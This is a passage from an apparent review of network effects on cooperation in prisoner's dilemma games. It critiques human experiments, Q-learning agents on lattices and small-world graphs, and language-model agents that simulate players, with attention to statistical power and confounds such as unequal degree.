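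Even where the rule predicts the outcome, people may not copy their neighbours as players in the theory do. Rand and colleagues suggest a simpler reason why cooperation might last when b/c is greater than k, which is that a single cooperating neighbour then covers the whole cost of cooperating. At Yale, cooperating cost 20 points and one cooperating neighbour gave back 60. This cannot be enough by itself, because cooperation declined in Brussels and Aragón, where a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour also earned more than it would if everyone defected. It earned 5 points instead of 4 in Brussels, and 7 instead of 0 in Aragón.

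Reciprocity between lasting partners is another possible explanation. A person with two neighbours can reward or punish each of them more precisely than a person with eight, who must treat them all alike. Rand and colleagues doubt that reciprocity explains their results, because cooperation declined in earlier experiments with fixed partners and in their own games with a low b/c. But a low b/c also makes reciprocity less rewarding, so these declines don't rule it out.

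Rand and colleagues compared fixed rings only with reshuffled ones, not with small-world or random networks. Their result therefore shows that keeping the same neighbours can sustain cooperation when the payoffs are favourable, but not that the shape of the ring matters. In Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod's simulations of players with memory, fixed random partners sustained cooperation as well as a lattice did.

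### What samples of this size can detect

People in the same group influence one another, so each group counts as one independent observation, regardless of how many people it has or how many decisions they make. The 1,229 students in Aragón therefore provide only two observations for the comparison between networks.

The next table gives the smallest true difference that a standard test at the 5 per cent level would detect four times out of five. The last column uses an illustrative standard deviation of 10 percentage points for cooperation levels across groups playing under the same conditions.

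| Comparison | Groups | Detectable difference, in standard deviations | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues, fixed or changing neighbours | 15 and 10 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale, fixed or changing neighbours | 7 and 6 | 1.7 | 17 |
| Rand and colleagues, online, same comparison where b/c > k | 12 and 12 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Grujić and Lenaerts, earnings shown or hidden | 5 and 4 | 2.2 | 22 |
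| Suri and Watts, small world or random graph | 4 and 4 | 2.4 | 24 |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice or unequal degrees | 1 and 1 | No estimate possible | No estimate possible |

In Cameron and Cintrón-Arias's simulations, rewiring a ring lowered cooperation by 12 to 14 percentage points. An experiment with four groups per network would usually miss an effect of that size, so the null results for clustering and small worlds rule out only very large effects. Suri and Watts's groups also varied a good deal. Contributions in two games on the ring of groups were so high that Suri and Watts ran extra games on that network.

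Treating each decision as independent can make a small sample look conclusive. Grujić and Lenaerts compared how often each person cooperated and found no significant difference between people who saw their neighbours' earnings and those who did not. But a regression on about 7,000 individual decisions gave a highly significant effect, equivalent to cooperation of about 33 rather than 41 per cent midway through the game. With only nine groups, an 8-point gap could easily be due to chance.

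Rand and colleagues corrected for dependence within groups, but the usual correction tends to overstate significance when there are few groups. Their Yale result (P = 0.039, 13 groups) is therefore less certain than its P value implies. The online experiment, with 48 groups, is stronger evidence.

Assuming the same variation, detecting a difference of 10 points between two networks would take 17 groups per network, and detecting 5 points would take 64. If Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had divided their students into groups of 16, they would have had about 38 groups per network, enough to detect a difference of 6 or 7 points. But groups that small have no room for large clusters, and the paths between players are already too short for shortcuts to make much difference.

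## Experiments with AI agents on lattices and small-world networks

People in the laboratory experiments rarely copied their most successful neighbours, and most AI agents are not built to do so either. Researchers have placed two kinds of AI agent on networks. Reinforcement learners try different actions and gradually shift towards those that have earned higher payoffs. Language models receive a description of the game and of earlier rounds, then output a choice.

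Under the copying rules, a player can adopt the strategies only of the neighbours it plays against. A learner plays its neighbours but does not copy them, so a cluster of cooperators cannot grow through imitation by adjacent defectors. A language model that sees its neighbours' earnings could imitate the highest earner but is not required to.

In this section, b is the benefit in the donation form unless the text mentions the temptation.

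### Why a learner might cooperate

Most of the learners below use Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate how much it will earn from action a in situation s. The situation might be the number of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. After each round, the agent updates the value it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + γ × highest Q in the new situation].

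The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future payoffs count. The agent usually picks the action with the higher value but sometimes explores by choosing at random. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network.

If γ is zero, only the current payoff counts, and the agent should learn to defect on any network. With a higher γ, it can learn to cooperate if its partners respond to what it does. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) calculate how high γ must be when a partner repeats the agent's last move. In the donation form, steady cooperation earns (b − c)/(1 − γ) in total and steady defection earns b, so cooperation earns more if γ is greater than c/b.

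Cooperation is harder to sustain when one choice applies to k neighbours, each of whom has k neighbours of its own. Suppose that a neighbour's chance of cooperating rises in proportion to the share of its neighbours who cooperated, by s in total as that share goes from none to all. An agent that switches to cooperation pays kc now. In the next round, each of its k neighbours is s/k more likely to cooperate, which is worth sb to the agent. Counting only that round, cooperation pays if

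b/c > k/(γs).

More neighbours therefore make cooperation harder for learners too, even though they don't copy each other. Path length does not appear in the condition. Triangles could help a little in later rounds, because linked neighbours also respond to each other.

### Learners on square lattices

In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave 2,500 learners on a square lattice between 1 and 12 neighbours each. The payoffs correspond to a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 11. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours and declined beyond that. With two neighbours, spells of cooperation lasted about 8 rounds and spells of defection about 20, so agents cooperated a little under 30 per cent of the time. With 12 neighbours, agents returned to defection after a single round of cooperation, and their rate of switching implies that they cooperated about 7 per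 cent of the time.

Ku and colleagues attribute the decline to too much information, because an agent with more neighbours has more situations to learn about and its choices become unstable. The condition above suggests another reason. With their γ of 0.9, cooperation is worthwhile only with nine or fewer neighbours, even if those neighbours respond as strongly as possible.

The rise between one and three neighbours may have a different cause. An agent gains nothing by cooperating with a neighbour that never observes it. Each agent drew its neighbours at random from the nearest cells. If each agent drew independently, the chance that a given neighbour also observed the agent was one in four for agents with one neighbour and three in four for agents with three.

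These learners cooperated in a game where cooperation would have died out among copiers. In Hauert and Szabó's simulations of the Fermi rule on a four-neighbour lattice, cooperators needed a b/c above 48 to survive. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same contrast on a full lattice, where some Q-learners kept cooperating as the temptation rose, while copiers under the Fermi rule soon all defected. Cooperation also increased as the researchers left more cells empty, which gave each agent fewer neighbours. However, the survival of cooperation means less among learners than among copiers, because a learner can always try an abandoned strategy again.

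Ku and colleagues found another difference on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many links. Agents with few neighbours cooperated fairly often, while hubs almost always defected. In models where players copy, hubs tend to be the most reliable cooperators. The condition above does not explain this difference, since most of a hub's neighbours have few links and should respond strongly to it. The explanation based on too many situations fits better.

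### Learners on rewired networks

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on networks with an average of four neighbours per agent. All agents shared one neural network, whose input was the last moves of the agent and its four neighbours. Agents in the same situation therefore had the same chance of cooperating, and the population had no lasting cooperators or defectors. The agents trained for 95,000 rounds, exploring less and less. Weng and Lee then switched off learning and measured cooperation over 5,000 rounds, with 30 runs for each setting.

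On the grid, agents cooperated less when they had explored more during training and when the payoffs were harsher. Weng and Lee attribute this to the shared neural network, which has to learn from every agent's random moves at once. When they added the current amount of exploration and the training progress to the network's inputs, cooperation no longer declined.

Their other remedy, splitting the agents into ten groups with separate networks, is less convincing. They report that it eased the collapse, but the groups cooperated so little that Weng and Lee had to lower their cut-off for collapse from 55 to 15 per cent cooperation.

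Exploration may also harm cooperation in a simpler way, by making neighbours less responsive. Weng and Lee compared networks at b/c = 5 and γ = 0.99. At those values, the condition above requires s to exceed 0.81 with four neighbours, so cooperation is no longer the better choice once about a fifth of all moves are random.

The comparison of networks gave a surprising result:

| Network | Cooperation with little exploration | As exploration increases |
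|---|---|---|
| Grid | Fairly high | Falls |
| Modular, four neighbours each | Nearly the same as on the grid | Falls |
| Random, four neighbours each | Nearly the same as on the grid | Falls |
| Small world, four neighbours on average | Low | Stays low |

(The abstract says that random networks eliminate cooperation, which contradicts these results.)

Weng and Lee suggest that long-range links in the small-world network disrupt local coordination. That cannot be the whole explanation, because agents cooperated as often on the random network, which consists almost entirely of such links, as on the grid. The average path is about 6 links long on the random network and 15 on the grid.

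Unequal degree is a more likely cause. If Weng and Lee used ordinary Watts-Strogatz rewiring with p = 0.1, for example, about three agents in ten would have had more or fewer than four neighbours. The neural network has four inputs for neighbours' moves and represents cooperation as 0, so an input left at zero for a missing neighbour would be the same as one for a cooperator. Repeating the experiment on a small world made by swapping the ends of links, which keeps every agent at four neighbours, would show whether this matters.

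Son and colleagues gave each of 32 agents its own neural network and placed them on 100 Watts-Strogatz graphs, with an average of four neighbours and p from 0 to 1. In each encounter, an agent played one random neighbour and saw only that neighbour's previous move. The ratio b/c was again 5. After 100,000 rounds, mutual defection was more common on graphs with more rewiring. On graphs with an average path longer than 3.5 links, it occurred in less than 60 per cent of encounters, but on some graphs with an average path shorter than 3 links, it occurred in more than 90 per cent.

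Son and colleagues conclude that short paths help defection spread, reasoning that every graph had the same average number of neighbours. But rewiring also removed triangles and made degrees unequal, and the study does not separate these effects from that of shorter paths. Weng and Lee's random network had short paths and equal degrees, and agents there cooperated as much as on the grid. Cooperation in Son and colleagues' study could therefore have fallen because rewiring broke the ring's triangles, which a four-neighbour grid does not have, or because it made degrees unequal. The agents also learned differently in the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

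Son and colleagues' results on other random graphs agree with the lattice results on degree. When they linked each pair of agents with a probability above 0.2, which gives at least six neighbours on average, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. They explain that an agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same strategy twice in a row, which has much the same effect as lowering γ.

### Language models in place of people

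Han and colleagues gave language models the instructions that Rand and colleagues had written for human players arranged in rings, and asked the models to act like a human. In the longer game, eight copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. In the shorter game, 25 copies played 15 rounds with every combination of two, four or six neighbours and a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. Han and colleagues ran each setting five times.

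| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring or changing neighbours (k = 2, b/c = 6) | More cooperation on the fixed ring | No lasting cooperation on the fixed ring; choices alternated from round to round | More cooperation with changing neighbours |
| Effect of b/c and k | Cooperation lasted if b/c > k | About 50% cooperation in every setting | Most cooperation with k = 2 and b/c > k; less as k rose |
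| Who earned more when b/c > k | Cooperators | Defectors | Defectors |

Han and colleagues conclude that language models do not recognize or use the structure of a network. This describes GPT-3.5 well, but GPT-4 did respond to the number of neighbours and the payoffs, although it cooperated more when its neighbours kept changing. With eight agents and two neighbours each, a neighbour had a two in seven chance of returning in the next round, so the changing groups were far from well-mixed. With five runs per setting, the experiments could reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more.

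In a separate test, some models reacted strongly to their neighbours. Han and colleagues surrounded one agent with four scripted cooperators and, after five rounds, turned one, two or three of them into defectors. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude cooperated at a high rate at first, but almost never did so when only one neighbour still cooperated. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model, initially cooperated about 50 per cent of the time.

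GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long superseded, and none of the later studies discussed here repeats the ring experiment. The closest is *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), which recreates the Aragón high-school experiment with nine open models on the lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each. The prompts called the two choices green and brown to make the models less likely to recognize the prisoner's dilemma.

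Cooperation differed greatly between models. The researchers picked Meta's Llama 4, whose average was closest to the students', for the remaining runs. The table shows how often players cooperated, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets:

| Network | Students | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Unequal degrees, fixed neighbours | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
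| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Unequal degrees, changing neighbours | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

With fixed neighbours, the network made little difference to either group. On the lattice, Llama 4 agents cooperated slightly more when their neighbours were fixed, but on the network with unequal degrees they cooperated slightly less. These differences come from single runs, so they may be due to chance.

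If 625 identical agents each cooperated with probability 0.29 in each of 51 rounds, chance alone would give their cooperation rates a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. For the Llama 4 agents, it was 7 points. The agents on the lattice thus hardly differed in how often they cooperated, whereas some students cooperated far more often than others. A population of near-identical agents has no lasting cooperators who could form a cluster.

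Llama 4 also reached its average differently from the students. On the fixed lattice, the chance that Llama 4 would cooperate again after cooperating differed from the students' by 39 percentage points, averaged across different shares of cooperating neighbours. A model whose average matches people's is therefore not a reliable guide to how people would behave on a network where they have not been tested.

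### Do shortcuts spread exploitation?

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, makes the most direct claim about language models on small-world networks. Qiu placed 50 copies of a small Llama model on networks where each copy had about four neighbours, and gave each copy one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Unlike players in the spatial models, these agents could treat each neighbour differently. They saw their history with each neighbour, that neighbour's personality type and the share of their own neighbours who had cooperated in the last round. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

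The cooperation rates below are the shares of links on which both agents cooperated, averaged over 20 rounds:

| Network | C | L | 50 agents, three random seeds | 100 agents | 300 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.09 | 3.0 | 0.478, 0.646, 0.521 | 0.553 | 0.550 |
| Small world, p = 0.1 | 0.34 | 3.6 | 0.456, 0.627, 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.498 |
| Small world, p = 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.0 | 0.367, 0.581, 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.495 |

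(C and L are for the networks of 50 agents.)

Qiu concludes that shortcuts act as "vectors of exploitation" that break up the cooperative clusters of a regular lattice. The three networks ranked in the same order in every comparison, including runs with two other models, Gemma and Qwen. With 50 agents, however, cooperation fell by an average of only 1.7 percentage points from the regular network to p = 0.1, while results on the regular network varied by 17 points between seeds.

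A bigger problem is that Qiu's regular network was not a lattice. A ring lattice of 50 nodes with four neighbours each has a clustering coefficient of 0.50 and an average path of 6.6 links. Qiu's network had a coefficient of 0.09 and an average path of 3.0, as expected of a random regular graph. The small-world network with p = 0.1 had more triangles and longer paths than this network, but slightly less cooperation. If anything, the explanation based on shortcuts predicts the opposite.

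Across the three networks, only inequality of degree rises steadily as cooperation falls. The standard deviation of degree is 0 on the regular network. For Watts-Strogatz networks of this kind, it is about 0.6 at p = 0.1 and 1.2 at p = 0.5. Unequal degree is therefore a better candidate explanation for the fall in cooperation than shortcuts are, though Qiu did not test it separately.

Qiu's checks also make it doubtful that exploitation spread from agent to agent. In games between two agents, removing the history of play left cooperation at about 49 per cent, so agents mostly followed their assigned personalities. Without personalities, cooperation fell to 7 per cent. On the networks, removing the prompt's line about neighbours' behaviour lowered cooperation to between 23 and 25 per cent and erased the differences between networks. The networks therefore seem to have mattered mainly through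 that line.

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) started groups of eight language-model agents on different networks, then let them add and drop links. Groups mixing four models cooperated 66 per cent of the time when they started on a Watts-Strogatz network and 76 per cent when they started on a random one. The researchers credit the random structure, but with a b/c of 2, fewer neighbours could also explain the gain. Agents began with an average of 2.5 neighbours on the random network and 6.25, out of a possible seven, on the Watts-Strogatz network.

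The choice of model and the wording of the prompt had larger effects. In the mixed groups, Mistral cooperated at least 94 per cent of the time on every network and Phi3 at most 37 per cent. Agents cooperated 93 per cent of the time when asked to maximize society's wealth, 89 per cent when asked to maximize their own, and 65 per cent under a neutral prompt. A comparison of networks therefore has to keep the model and the prompt the same.

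### Which findings researchers have tested with AI agents

| Question from the earlier research | Reinforcement learners | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Do more neighbours reduce cooperation? | Yes, beyond three or four | Yes for GPT-4 on rings, no for GPT-3.5 |
| Does full rewiring matter if degrees stay equal? | No, starting from a four-neighbour grid | Not tested against a true lattice |
| Does ordinary small-world rewiring matter? | Less cooperation, cause unclear | Not tested against a true lattice |
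| Do triangles help if degrees are equal? | Not isolated | Not isolated |
| Do shortcuts matter if the triangles remain? | Not tested | Not tested |
| Can a few defectors invade a network of cooperators? | Not tested | Only with one agent and scripted neighbours |

None of these studies compares a hexagonal or eight-neighbour lattice, where triangles helped players who imitated their best neighbour, with a rewired version of the same lattice. Roca and colleagues' comparison of the eight-neighbour lattice with rewired networks would also suit AI agents, but networks of 32 or 50 agents are too small for it because their paths are short even before rewiring.

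Learning agents respond to their neighbours instead of copying them, so testing whether defectors can invade needs a different design. Researchers could train agents until most of them cooperate, make a few defect permanently, and measure how far from each defector the others stop cooperating. Placing some of the defectors at the ends of shortcuts would show whether defection reaches distant parts of the network.
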